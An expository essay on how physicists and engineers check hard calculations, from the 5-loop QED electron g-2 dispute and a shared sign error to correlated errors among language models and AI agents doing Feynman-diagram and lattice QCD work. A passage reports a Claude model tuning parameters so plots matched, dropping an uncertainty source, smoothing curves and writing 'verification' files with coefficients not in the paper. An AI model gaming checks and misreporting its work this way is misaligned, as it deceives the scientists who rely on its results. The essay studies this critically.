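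Volkov (2019) made the first independent check of Set V in *Calculating the 5-loop QED contribution to the electron anomalous magnetic moment* and obtained 6.793 ± 0.090. This differed from the earlier value by 4.8σ, or 4.8 times the uncertainty in the difference. If both groups had estimated their uncertainties correctly, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 600,000 tries.

The two calculations shared little beyond the theory. Volkov subtracted the infinities differently and integrated each diagram separately, counting mirror images once, which gave 3,213 integrals. The Kinoshita group used VEGAS, a standard Monte Carlo program that uses the results of early rounds to choose where to place later points. Volkov instead used each diagram's structure to work out in advance where to sample it. Volkov also published the value of every diagram so that others could check the result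 in parts.

Five years later, Volkov calculated the remaining diagrams too (*Calculation of the total 10-th order QED contribution*, 2024). The results agreed with the Kinoshita group's values in every class. Volkov also recalculated Set V, using new programs and a modified way of subtracting infinities, and got 6.857 ± 0.081. Combining this with the 2019 result gave 6.828 ± 0.060, and the disagreement with the Kinoshita group's value for Set V was now 5σ.

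Experiment couldn't show which value of Set V was right, because predicting the magnetic moment requires a value for α, and Volkov notes that the best measurements of α, made with caesium and rubidium atoms, disagree by 5.4σ. Switching between those two measurements changes the prediction more than 20 times as much as switching between the two values of Set V.

### Finding the disagreement

Three of Kinoshita's former collaborators and a new colleague resolved the dispute in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024). They split the group's most recent total, 7.604 ± 0.140, and Volkov's 2019 result, 6.824 ± 0.089, into 389 parts and compared them part by part.

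The two sets of results could not be compared directly, because the two methods divide the same total differently. For the part called X001, Aoyama and colleagues had −0.161, while Volkov's nine diagrams added up to 0.581. The difference of −0.742 should come entirely from the two ways of subtracting infinities. Aoyama and colleagues calculated this difference separately, from simpler integrals with at most four loops, and got −0.739. That left −0.003 ± 0.006 unexplained, which is consistent with zero.

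They reported no apparent inconsistency in any of the 389 parts and concluded that both sides had set up their integrals correctly. But their table includes a few differences well outside the stated uncertainties, such as 0.0103 ± 0.0006 for X352. The three most striking add up to less than 0.06, so they can't explain a gap of 0.78.

The unexplained differences added up to the whole gap because too many of them had the same sign. Nearly all of the discrepancy came from 98 integrals in which, at exactly one place, the electron emits a photon and reabsorbs it with nothing happening in between. The group's value was higher than Volkov's in 90 of the 98. The average difference was about 0.010, and the typical uncertainty of a single difference was about 0.007, so most of the differences looked insignificant individually.

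Random errors partly cancel when the 98 terms are added, so the uncertainty of the total is only about 10 (√98) times that of a typical term, or 0.073. But a bias in one direction accumulates to 98 times its typical size, or 0.994. A difference of 1.4σ in a typical term therefore became more than 13σ in the total.

With X024, by contrast, one large mistake was obvious in its own integral but almost disappeared in the uncertainty of the total. Physicists therefore need to compare both individual parts and sums over related parts.

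Aoyama and colleagues recalculated the 98 integrals with at least ten billion points each, which took about 32 million processor-core hours. Each new value was consistent with the old one, but 85 of the 98 were lower. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of a split this lopsided would be less than one in a trillion. The sum fell by 0.803, and the revised value of Set V was 6.800 ± 0.128, which agrees well with Volkov's value.

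The group had overlooked these integrals because they seemed relatively easy, and had spent its extra computing time on integrals with larger stated uncertainties. Nobody has identified exactly what caused the bias, but Monte Carlo programs can produce this kind of error when a function has a narrow spike. Most runs miss the spike, so they give a slightly wrong average and an uncertainty that is too small.

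The two totals now agree better than their parts do. Subtracting the published figures shows that the new sum of the 98 integrals is still about 0.19 above Volkov's, or roughly 4σ. The sum of the other 291 is about 0.21 below Volkov's, which is only about 1.4σ because its uncertainty is larger. The two differences nearly cancel in the totals. One of the calculations may therefore still have a small bias, but it would change the predicted magnetic moment by only about a tenth of the experimental uncertainty, which is too little to matter yet.

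### The arithmetic of independence

In its 2018 recalculation, the Kinoshita group had found a programming error but not this bias. After the group corrected X024, its old and new values of Set V were 7.465 and 7.791, which agreed within their uncertainties but were both too high. The new run used different variables but the same integration program, so the two runs probably shared the bias.

A small overlap of this kind can remove most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose two programs each give a wrong result 5% of the time. If their faults are unrelated, both are wrong in 5% × 5% = 0.25% of cases. But if one of those five percentage points has a common source, such as a wrong formula that both programmers copied from a textbook, both are wrong in about 1.16% of cases. The shared fault accounts for 1%, and coincidences among their other faults account for the rest.

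| Number of programs | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, if one point is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.007% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0003% |

Adding a third or fourth program that uses the same textbook achieves almost nothing. To get below 1%, somebody has to derive the formula again.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the answer is a number than when it is yes or no. When two teams get the same number, such as 6.8, the main worry is a shared error, because unrelated errors rarely produce the same number. But two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree, even if their causes are unrelated. The two Lean kernels, for example, accepted the false Collatz proof because of unrelated bugs.

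### A minus sign that several groups agreed on

A plus or minus sign also has only two possible values, and several groups of physicists once agreed on the wrong one for a small contribution to the magnetic moment of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. This contribution, called hadronic light-by-light scattering, comes from photons that affect each other through short-lived particles made of quarks, the most important of which is the neutral pion.

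In *Hadronic Light-by-light Scattering Contribution to Muon g − 2* (1996), Hayakawa, Kinoshita and Sanda found that the main part of this contribution was negative. Two other groups also got a negative sign. In 2001, Marc Knecht and Andreas Nyffeler reported that the sign was positive.

Hayakawa and Kinoshita, in *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution*, describe how they found the mistake:

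1. They repeated their own calculation of the pion's contribution and got −55.6 again, in units of 10⁻¹¹.
2. They put Knecht and Nyffeler's formula into their own integration program and got +55.6. The integration was therefore sound, and the error had to be in an earlier step.
3. They derived that formula themselves with FORM, a program for algebra, and got the opposite sign. Knecht and Nyffeler had used a different program, REDUCE.
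4. They tested both programs on a short identity whose correct value is −24. REDUCE gave −24 and FORM gave +24.

FORM was following its own convention for a symbol called the ε-tensor, and that convention ignores a minus sign that comes from the difference between space and time. Kinoshita had used FORM successfully for other magnetic-moment calculations, but that was no evidence that he and Hayakawa were handling this symbol correctly. Repeating the calculation with the same software did not help either.

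A 1985 calculation had found the correct positive sign by accident. It had the same problem with the ε-tensor, but a second sign error cancelled it. When the physicists corrected the second error in the 1990s, the result became wrong.

The correction reduced the gap between the muon measurement and the theory from 2.6σ to 1.6σ. Some physicists had seen the larger gap as possible evidence of new particles. FORM's convention explains Hayakawa and Kinoshita's error, but not necessarily those of the other groups. Their mistakes may have been unrelated, since any two groups that get a sign wrong will get the same wrong sign.

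### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers have tried to use independent recomputation to make software safer. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. This works very well if the programs fail independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students weren't allowed to communicate. Every program passed 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

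A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of the joint failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such results to people reading an ambiguous specification in the same way, choosing similar designs and reasoning alike. Keeping the students apart did not remove any of these causes.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

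Voting still cut failures by a factor of about three. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that went with the majority failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures by a factor of several hundred, to an average of less than one in a million.

### How often language models make the same mistake

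Language models from different companies have even more in common than students with the same specification, because their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Comparing two models' answers would therefore reveal only about 40% of their joint mistakes, instead of 67%.

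Models from the same company made more similar errors, but choosing models from different companies didn't eliminate shared errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

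Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. This adjustment is necessary because two good models agree often just by being right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. The measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

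so it is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree.

Goel and colleagues also asked models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy, so a judge is likely to miss errors that it would have made itself. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model from Meta only 67%.

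Most of the models in these two studies are now old, but newer measurements are no more reassuring. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from how similar each pair's errors were, so comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it represents only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would look like a mistake that every model shares.

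A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted by models that shared the same mistake.

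The evidence on forecasting is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but those figures come from earlier research. Any surprising event also makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, so part of the correlation may have nothing to do with how the models reason.

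### One model checking another

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that every model tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. This is a good reason not to let a model check its own work.

A different model is usually a better checker than the one that produced the answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions, then measured how much accuracy rose when only approved answers were kept. Checkers from a different model family improved accuracy the most, and models checking themselves improved it the least. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve wrong answers from their own family. One possible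 reason is that these models already check their work while solving a problem, so the remaining errors are ones they can't detect.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second reviewer finds more errors when it is a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

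The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model, so a reviewer has to be capable as well as different. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

Planted errors are still useful because they let people measure how many mistakes two reviewers both miss, instead of assuming the reviewers are independent. But planted errors may not resemble a model's own errors. If the model's own errors are more likely to come from something both reviewers learned in training, both reviewers will miss a larger share of them than the test suggests.

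## Properties a correct answer must have: multi-loop calculations by AI agents

A second reviewer, human or AI, may miss the same errors as the first. Physicists who work with Feynman diagrams can also check a result against consistency constraints, which are properties their theories require of every correct answer. In 2026 several groups gave Feynman diagram calculations to AI agents and relied on these constraints to catch the agents' errors.

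### From diagrams to a number

Most of these calculations are in quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons. They usually go through five steps:

1. **List the diagrams.** A program can generate every diagram up to a given number of loops.
2. **Do the algebra.** Each diagram stands for an integral, multiplied by factors for the particles' spin and "colour", which is QCD's version of electric charge.
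3. **Reduce the integrals.** Algebraic identities express thousands of integrals in terms of a much smaller number, called master integrals.
4. **Evaluate the master integrals**, with a formula or numerically.
5. **Renormalise.** Many of the integrals are infinite in four dimensions, so physicists work in 4 − 2ε dimensions, where ε is a small number. The infinities then appear as terms such as 1/ε and 1/ε², called poles. Physicists absorb these into the definitions of masses, charges and similar quantities, and then set ε to zero.

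The third step works like an exercise from calculus. Let Iₙ be the integral of xⁿe⁻ˣ from zero to infinity. Integration by parts gives Iₙ = n × Iₙ₋₁, so I₅ = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × I₀ = 120 I₀. Someone who needs a hundred of these integrals only has to evaluate I₀ directly.

The intermediate expressions in a calculation are too long to read. The spin algebra for quarks involves traces of matrix products, and one trace of 12 matrices can expand into 10,395 terms. To get a probability, physicists also have to multiply the diagrams in pairs. Kang, Vogelsang and Zhang (2026), in *FEYNFACET*, count 25 diagrams for two gluons colliding to produce three. This gives 325 pairs for each arrangement of spins, and the calculation covers only the first correction.

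### What the constraints are and what they catch

**Independence of the gauge parameter.** The equations of QCD describe the gluon field in a partly redundant way, so physicists have to choose a convention, which they label with a number ξ, the gauge parameter. Individual diagrams depend on ξ, but it must cancel in any physical result, so physicists can leave it as a symbol and check that it does. If one diagram contributes 2 + 3ξ and another 5 − 3ξ, the total is 7. If someone counted the second diagram twice, the total would be 12 − 3ξ, and the leftover ξ would reveal the mistake. This test is good at catching missing diagrams and wrong relative factors, but it misses an error that multiplies every diagram by the same factor.

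**Cancellation of infinities.** No poles can remain after renormalisation and the other standard subtractions. In a particle collision, for example, some of the infinities from loops must cancel those from the emission of very low-energy gluons. A leftover pole usually means that the calculation omits a contribution or has a sign error.

**No logarithms multiplying a pole.** Physicists remove infinities by adjusting constants of the theory, such as masses and charges. These constants can't depend on the momentum p of a particular particle, so a term like ln(p²)/ε can't remain in the total. Individual two-loop diagrams do contain such terms. In a simplified example, with L = ln(p²) in suitable units and without the terms that vanish as ε goes to zero:

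- The two-loop diagram gives 1/(2ε²) − L/ε + L².
- The diagram that subtracts the infinity of the inner loop gives −1/ε² + L/ε − L²/2.
- The sum is −1/(2ε²) + L²/2.

If someone lost a factor of ½ and doubled the first line, a term −L/ε would remain in the sum.

**Symmetry under exchange.** A correct result doesn't change when you swap two identical particles. If it does change, someone has probably mixed up the particles' momenta. Kang and colleagues ran this test on pairs of outgoing gluons.

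**Known limits.** A new formula must agree with an old one wherever both apply, for instance when a momentum goes to zero or a quark becomes very heavy. This test is especially valuable because it checks the finite part of the answer, which remains after the poles are removed.

### Predicting a two-loop coefficient from one loop

The highest poles at each loop order follow from the results at lower orders. The strength of the strong force, α_s, gives a simple example. Let a = α_s/4π. The factor that relates the coupling in the original equations to the finite one that physicists use is

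Z = 1 − β₀a/ε + (β₀²/ε² − β₁/2ε)a² + …

Here β₀ comes from one-loop diagrams, and β₁ first appears in two-loop diagrams. The highest poles form a geometric series, 1 − x + x² − …, with x = β₀a/ε, because the original coupling can't depend on the energy scale at which physicists choose to define the finite coupling. If the coefficient of a²/ε² were anything other than β₀², the original coupling would depend on that scale.

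The value of β₀ is 11 minus two-thirds of the number of quark flavours. For five flavours it is 23/3, so the coefficient of a²/ε² must be (23/3)² = 529/9, or about 58.8. If an agent adds up all the two-loop diagrams and gets 55, it has made a mistake, and a physicist can tell without doing the two-loop calculation.

The one-loop result determines the coefficient of a²/ε², which is about 58.8 for five flavours, but not the coefficient of a²/ε, which is about −19.3. An agent could get the first right and the second wrong. Checking the a²/ε² coefficient against the one-loop result also doesn't show whether five is the right number of flavours. If the agent used six throughout, β₀ would be 7, the coefficient of a²/ε² would be 49, and the result would still pass.

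### Three calculations by Claude agents

Erik Lundstrum of Columbia University used Claude agents for three calculations that lattice physicists need. Lattice simulations and diagram calculations define some quantities differently, and Lundstrum's results convert between the two definitions. The first calculation concerns weak decays of the strange quark and has one loop and only 12 diagrams. The second has two loops and concerns a slight difference between matter and antimatter in kaons, particles that contain a strange quark. The third has one loop and concerns neutrinoless double beta decay, a hypothetical type of radioactive decay.

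Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, explains how to check an agent's calculation without reading most of the code. The agent built the first calculation from small blocks that Lundstrum could test separately. One block evaluated integrals with existing software, and reading its short program was enough to check it. For another block, which rewrote products of spin matrices in a standard form, Lundstrum worked out several examples by hand and required the agent to reproduce them. Lundstrum also checked the colour factors by hand.

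After the agent had assembled the blocks, Lundstrum applied four checks to the whole result:

1. The poles that depend on ξ match the known renormalisation factor for the quark field.
2. No pole multiplies a term that contains the external momenta.
3. The remaining poles don't depend on ξ.
4. The poles agree with published values.

Each of these checks revealed a problem. Claude rarely made the typing or algebra mistakes that people make, but it made wrong assumptions when its instructions weren't strict enough. Some steps treated the spin matrices as four-dimensional and others used 4 − 2ε dimensions. This matters because (4 − 2ε)/ε is 4/ε − 2, and replacing 4 − 2ε with 4 too early loses the −2. The steps also differed in how they treated γ₅, the matrix that distinguishes left-handed from right-handed particles. Its usual definition works only in four dimensions. Physicists have several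 ways to extend it, but can't switch between them partway through a calculation. Claude also rearranged quark fields too early, using an identity that is exact only in four dimensions.

After the four checks passed, Lundstrum compared the result with that of a collaborator who had done the same calculation without Claude. The two results agreed completely on the first comparison.

For the two-loop calculation, Lundstrum tested fewer intermediate steps and relied more on the global checks. Lundstrum (2026) reports in *Two-loop RI/SMOM-MS matching factors for the renormalization of bi-local operators* that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote all the code under close supervision. In the final version, the poles don't depend on ξ, no terms like ln(p²)/ε remain, and the 1/ε² coefficients match the values predicted from the one-loop results. The 1/ε coefficients, which can't be predicted from the one-loop results,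 agree with earlier publications.

Lundstrum tested the finite parts separately. They should grow no faster than the square of the charm quark's mass. At first they failed because Claude had used two notations for the charm mass in different sets of diagrams. With that corrected, Lundstrum set the external momenta to zero and reproduced published results exactly.

Lattice physicists need the finite parts at nonzero momentum, where there were no published values to compare with. Lundstrum tested these by making the charm quark heavier relative to the momentum, which should reproduce the zero-momentum results, and it did in tests up to a squared mass-to-momentum ratio of 150. But the lattice calculations use squared ratios between about 0.2 and 1.1. An error in a term that fades for a heavy quark might pass this test and still matter at those ratios. It would be useful for someone to repeat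 the two-loop calculation independently, as the collaborator did for the first one.

The third calculation took only a few hours. Lundstrum gave a new agent the instructions and code from the first calculation and told it to follow the same steps. The poles it computed matched published values on the first attempt.

### Three algebra programs with the same inputs

Kang and colleagues used agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models to write programs for a range of QCD calculations. The new results describe how a collision passes a quark's spin on to an outgoing quark. For these and the other collision calculations, the agents did the spin and colour algebra three times, once each in FeynCalc, FORM and Tracer.

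Comparing the three programs' results is a good defence against problems like FORM's sign convention, which led Hayakawa and Kinoshita to the wrong sign in their muon calculation. The programs handle γ₅ and colour differently, so they are unlikely to produce the same error there. FORM users, for instance, have to set the dimension to 4 − 2ε before declaring certain indices. Otherwise the indices are four-dimensional and some terms disappear without warning, which a comparison with the other programs can reveal.

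But all three versions start from the same generated diagrams, then use the same master integrals and the same programs for reducing the integrals and assembling the answer. An error in any of these shared parts would affect all three equally, so their agreement is evidence only about the algebra. Kang and colleagues tested the shared parts by checking that the poles cancel and by reproducing published results for 16 classes of proton collision, both with and without polarised protons. For the new proton results, they also had a second program carry out the final assembly, although it used the same reduced integrals.

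### Integral bases that a program can test

Agents can experiment more freely when a program can directly test the property that physicists want, as it can for the choice of master integrals, called a basis. Physicists often evaluate master integrals by solving equations for how they change with the energies and masses. These equations express each integral's rate of change as a combination of the master integrals. In the best kind of basis, ε appears in the equations only as an overall factor. This makes them much easier to solve, because the leading terms of the solution are constants and each later term in ε comes from integrating the one before.

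Nobody has a method that finds a good basis for every problem. Jian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CANON*, describe the task as "search-heavy" but "verification-light". Their agents propose a basis, and separate programs check whether ε factors out of every equation. If it doesn't, the agents try again. This process produced bases for three problems, with 37, 61 and 40 master integrals. With additional private software, it produced a basis for a problem with 426 master integrals in less than 48 hours.

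In *Agent-guided construction of Feynman integral bases*, Petit Rosàs and Torres Bobadilla (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 on problems for which the ideal form requires complicated new functions, so they accepted equations with no poles in ε and no power of ε above the second. A program tests a basis by substituting random numbers for the energies and masses, keeping ε exact, and counting the entries that break these rules. One random point is enough to reveal every pole in ε, barring an unlucky cancellation.

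One of the problems is the collision of an electron and a positron to produce two muons and a photon. It has 232 master integrals, which depend on seven quantities. Claude's first basis for the whole problem had 23,254 entries with unwanted poles. Over eight days the program accepted about 155 changes, after which no such entries remained. The whole project, including later improvements to the basis, cost about $1,800 at list prices.

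Every proposed change had to pass the same exact tests, so a bad idea from Claude could waste computing time but couldn't get into the final basis. Claude's other conclusions weren't tested this way. It once concluded that the equations for two groups of integrals couldn't be put in the ideal form. Petit Rosàs and Torres Bobadilla had to correct it, because this was true only while Claude kept certain other parts of the basis fixed. A program can quickly confirm that a proposed basis works, but it has no comparable test for the claim that no basis works.

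### Errors that satisfy the constraints

Many errors affect only the finite part of an answer. In the logarithm example, adding 3 to the first line would change the final result by 3 but leave every pole unchanged. Kang and colleagues deliberately made a realistic error of this kind. Before subtracting the infinities, they replaced one ingredient with its four-dimensional value, which dropped a term proportional to ε. That term would have multiplied 1/ε, so dropping it changed the final answer. The error can't affect the poles, so checking that they cancel would not have revealed it.

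Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz had a similar problem when he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation about the debris from electron–positron collisions. In *Vibe physics*, he recounts that Claude, GPT and Gemini all had trouble with the standard convention for removing poles, which also removes certain constants. None of them could resolve a stray ln(4π), about 2.5. Schwartz usually took agreement among the three models as a good sign, but in a few cases all three had missed the same terms.

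A calculation can also satisfy the constraints but answer the wrong question, as in the example with six quark flavours. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Diagrammatica* that correctness in this field depends on implicit conventions that a program can't easily check. In their system, the agent writes a short description of the diagrams for a person to review, and trusted software then does the algebra. The reviewer may still miss a mistake. The central formula in Schwartz's project was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked so natural that Schwartz, an expert on the subject, took hours to identify it as the problem.

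Agents may also leave out a check. In *From nested soft-collinear subtraction to NNLO QCD predictions with large language models*, Devoto, Melnikov and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs to calculate Higgs boson production. One agent found a mistake in the physicists' own published formula by testing how the result depended on an arbitrary energy scale. But the agents didn't do the routine check of whether the result depended on technical cut-offs in the numerical integration. They had copied the cut-offs from a program for a different process, and discovered the problem only when their results disagreed with publicly available code. Devoto and colleagues recommend explicitly telling agents to perform the checks that experts routinely use.

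The most worrying possibility is that an agent adjusts its result until it passes the checks. Schwartz found that Claude had been changing parameters to make its plots match instead of looking for the errors. When Schwartz asked for an uncertainty band, Claude left out one source because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. It also wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. Schwartz then took Claude through the field's standard cross-checks one at a time, and each exposed bugs. Lundstrum, who used later Claude models, reports no faked results.

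### Why it helps to hold a check back

A check becomes weaker evidence when an agent can keep revising its work until the check passes. Suppose one wrong version in 20 passes by chance. If an agent produces 20 unrelated wrong versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A second, unrelated check that is equally strict, and that the agent has never seen and so can't tune its answer to, would still catch 19 out of 20 of the wrong versions that passed the first.

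This is why Lundstrum's comparison with the collaborator is strong evidence. Lundstrum had already used the poles to find and correct mistakes, so it was less surprising that they came out right. The collaborator's result played no part in those corrections, and it matched Lundstrum's the first time they were compared. If the two had disagreed and Lundstrum had searched for errors until they matched, their agreement would have meant less.

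Repeated attempts do much less harm in the search for integral bases, because a basis that passes the exact test is a good basis by definition, however many others failed before it. A wrong value for a physical quantity, by contrast, can still have poles that cancel. The main risk in the basis search is that the test used an unlucky point or a faulty reduction. Petit Rosàs and Torres Bobadilla guarded against this for the muon problem by rebuilding the final test from scratch, without using the reductions from Claude's run.

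Some physicists use the constraints to find the answer itself, a method called bootstrapping. They write down a general expression with many unknown coefficients, then impose one constraint after another until only one possibility remains. *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) reports that this has worked through eight loops for some quantities in a simplified relative of QCD. A constraint that helped to fix the coefficients can't serve as an independent check, since the answer will satisfy it automatically. He, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Bootstrapping the Four-Point NMHV Stress-Tensor Form Factor*, used one set of constraints to determine a three-loop result in the same theory. They then tested the result in other ways, including by checking how it behaves when the energy of one or two particles goes to zero.

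In autumn 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Science platform to extend one of the eight-loop results to nine loops, for about $1,000. According to *It Got to My Field*, a post on the blog 4gravitons by a former researcher in the field, the company picked the problem from a list of challenges in an earlier post. The blogger notes that the solution to this problem was particularly easy to verify and that others might not be. Anthropic contacted the physicist most closely associated with the problem only after solving it. The blogger asked the company to talk to the relevant scientists before attempting any of the other challenges, partly to make sure that it understood the problem and had a plan for verifying the result.

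## Lattice QCD: agreement among groups, blinding and exact correction

Feynman diagrams are useful when each extra loop contributes less than the one before. For quarks and gluons at low energies, the contributions don't shrink, so physicists simulate the fields on a grid instead. This gives an estimate with an error bar, and nobody knows how to supply a certificate for it. The hardest public test of such estimates has been a calculation for the muon's magnetic moment.

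The calculation concerns hadronic vacuum polarisation, in which a photon near the muon briefly turns into quarks and back. This process contributes only about 0.006% of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment but most of the uncertainty in the prediction. The sign error described earlier was in a different contribution, light-by-light scattering. Values below are in units of 10⁻¹⁰.

### How a simulation produces a number

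1. The computer generates snapshots of the gluon field, called configurations. The theory gives every configuration a probability, and the program has to produce configurations in those proportions.
2. In each configuration, the program measures how closely the electric current at one moment is related to the current a time t later. The average over all configurations is C(t). Physicists express t as a distance in femtometres (fm). A proton is a little under 2 fm across.
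3. The program multiplies C(t) by a known function K(t) and adds up the results. The contribution is α² ∫ K(t) C(t) dt, where α is the fine-structure constant.
4. The physicists repeat this with finer grids and larger boxes, then extrapolate to zero spacing and infinite volume.

The first two steps produce statistical errors, which grow exponentially at large t. More configurations reduce these errors but don't remove systematic ones, such as those from the extrapolation.

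For example, suppose a simulation gives 190 at a spacing of 0.10 fm and 205 at 0.05 fm. If the error is proportional to the square of the spacing, halving the spacing removes three-quarters of it. The increase of 15 is therefore three-quarters of the original error, so that error was 20 and the answer at zero spacing is 210. A third simulation at 0.07 fm should then give about 200. If it gives 202 instead, the error isn't simply proportional to the square, and a curve through all three points gives 206.3 at zero spacing, though nobody knows the correct curve in advance.

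The Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal (BMW) collaboration dealt with this by trying about 500,000 extrapolations, as Borsanyi, Fodor and colleagues (2020) report in *Leading hadronic contribution to the muon magnetic moment from lattice QCD*. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, give the weight of each one as

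exp[−½(χ² + 2k − n)],

where χ² measures how badly the curve fits, k is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of data points. An extra parameter raises the weight only if it lowers χ² by more than 2. The spread of the weighted results becomes part of the error bar, but it can't account for a type of curve that nobody tried.

| Source of error | BMW 2017 | BMW 2020 |
|---|---|---|
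| Limited number of configurations | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| Finite box | 13.5 | 2.5 |
| Extrapolation to zero spacing | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Differences between up and down quarks, and their electric charges | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 19 | 5.5 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual errors, so reducing the smaller ones does little until the largest has been reduced.

Outsiders can't easily repeat such a calculation. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's next result, which added one finer grid with a spacing of 0.048 fm and about 400 million points. Simulating that grid took nearly as much computing as the entire 2020 calculation. The group used supercomputers in Germany, France, Italy, Finland and Australia. It published the data behind its extrapolations, so other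 people can redo that step. The code that generates the configurations is available on request, subject to possible export controls, but few people have the computing time to run it.

### Two values for one contribution

Physicists can also obtain this contribution from experiments. When an electron and a positron collide, they can turn into a photon, which then turns into quarks. Physicists measure how often this happens at each energy and use a known formula to calculate the vacuum polarisation. The most important outcome is a pair of pions, the lightest particles made of quarks.

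The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, which brings theorists and experimenters together to agree on a reference prediction, used collision data in 2020 and got 693.1 ± 4.0. Borsanyi and colleagues, in the BMW lattice calculation, got 707.5 ± 5.5. The gap was only a little over 2σ. In April 2021 the first measurement from Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, brought the discrepancy with the reference prediction to 4.2σ, which many physicists took as a hint of unknown particles. Using the BMW value instead removed most of the discrepancy. *Nature* published the BMW result the same day Fermilab announced its measurement.

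At first the collision data seemed to have more support. Three analyses had given 694.0, 692.8 and 692.3, while earlier lattice results were too imprecise to settle the matter. But the three analyses used the same experimental data, as Borsanyi and colleagues pointed out, so their agreement was only weak evidence that the data were right. The experiments themselves were independent, though, and Borsanyi and colleagues saw no reason to think they were all biased the same way.

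### Comparing one precise part

Other lattice groups couldn't yet match BMW's precision for the whole contribution, but they could for part of it. They multiplied the integrand by a "window" function that is close to 1 when t is between 0.4 and 1.0 fm and falls smoothly to zero outside that range:

½ [tanh((t − 0.4)/0.15) − tanh((t − 1.0)/0.15)].

The window excludes short distances, where the grid's effects are complicated, and long distances, where noise and the size of the box cause the most trouble. It holds about a third of the total. Physicists can also calculate it from collision data by weighting each energy differently, so all the methods can be compared on one quantity.

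Because the errors were much smaller in the window, the BMW result and the collision data differed there by 3.7σ. BMW's result for the largest part of the window also differed by 2.2σ from a 2018 result by another lattice collaboration, RBC/UKQCD. RBC/UKQCD then repeated its calculation with several independent blinded analyses, which Blum, Boyle and colleagues (2023) describe in *An update of Euclidean windows of the hadronic vacuum polarization*. BMW's newer value for that part of the window, 206.92 ± 0.50, agrees within 1σ with the new RBC/UKQCD value and seven other lattice results, including BMW's own from 2020.

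This agreement is good evidence because the groups represent quarks on the grid in different ways. These representations cause different errors at finite grid spacing, so a mistake in one group's extrapolation is unlikely to reappear in the others. However, the groups share the underlying theory and many techniques.

The collision experiments, meanwhile, don't agree with each other. Boccaletti and colleagues compared their value for the full window, 236.29 ± 0.57, with values based on different measurements of pion pairs:

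| Source of the pion data | Difference from the lattice value |
|---|---|
| KLOE (Italy) | 6.2σ |
| BaBar (California) | 3.5σ |
| Decays of the tau, a heavier relative of the muon | 2.7σ |
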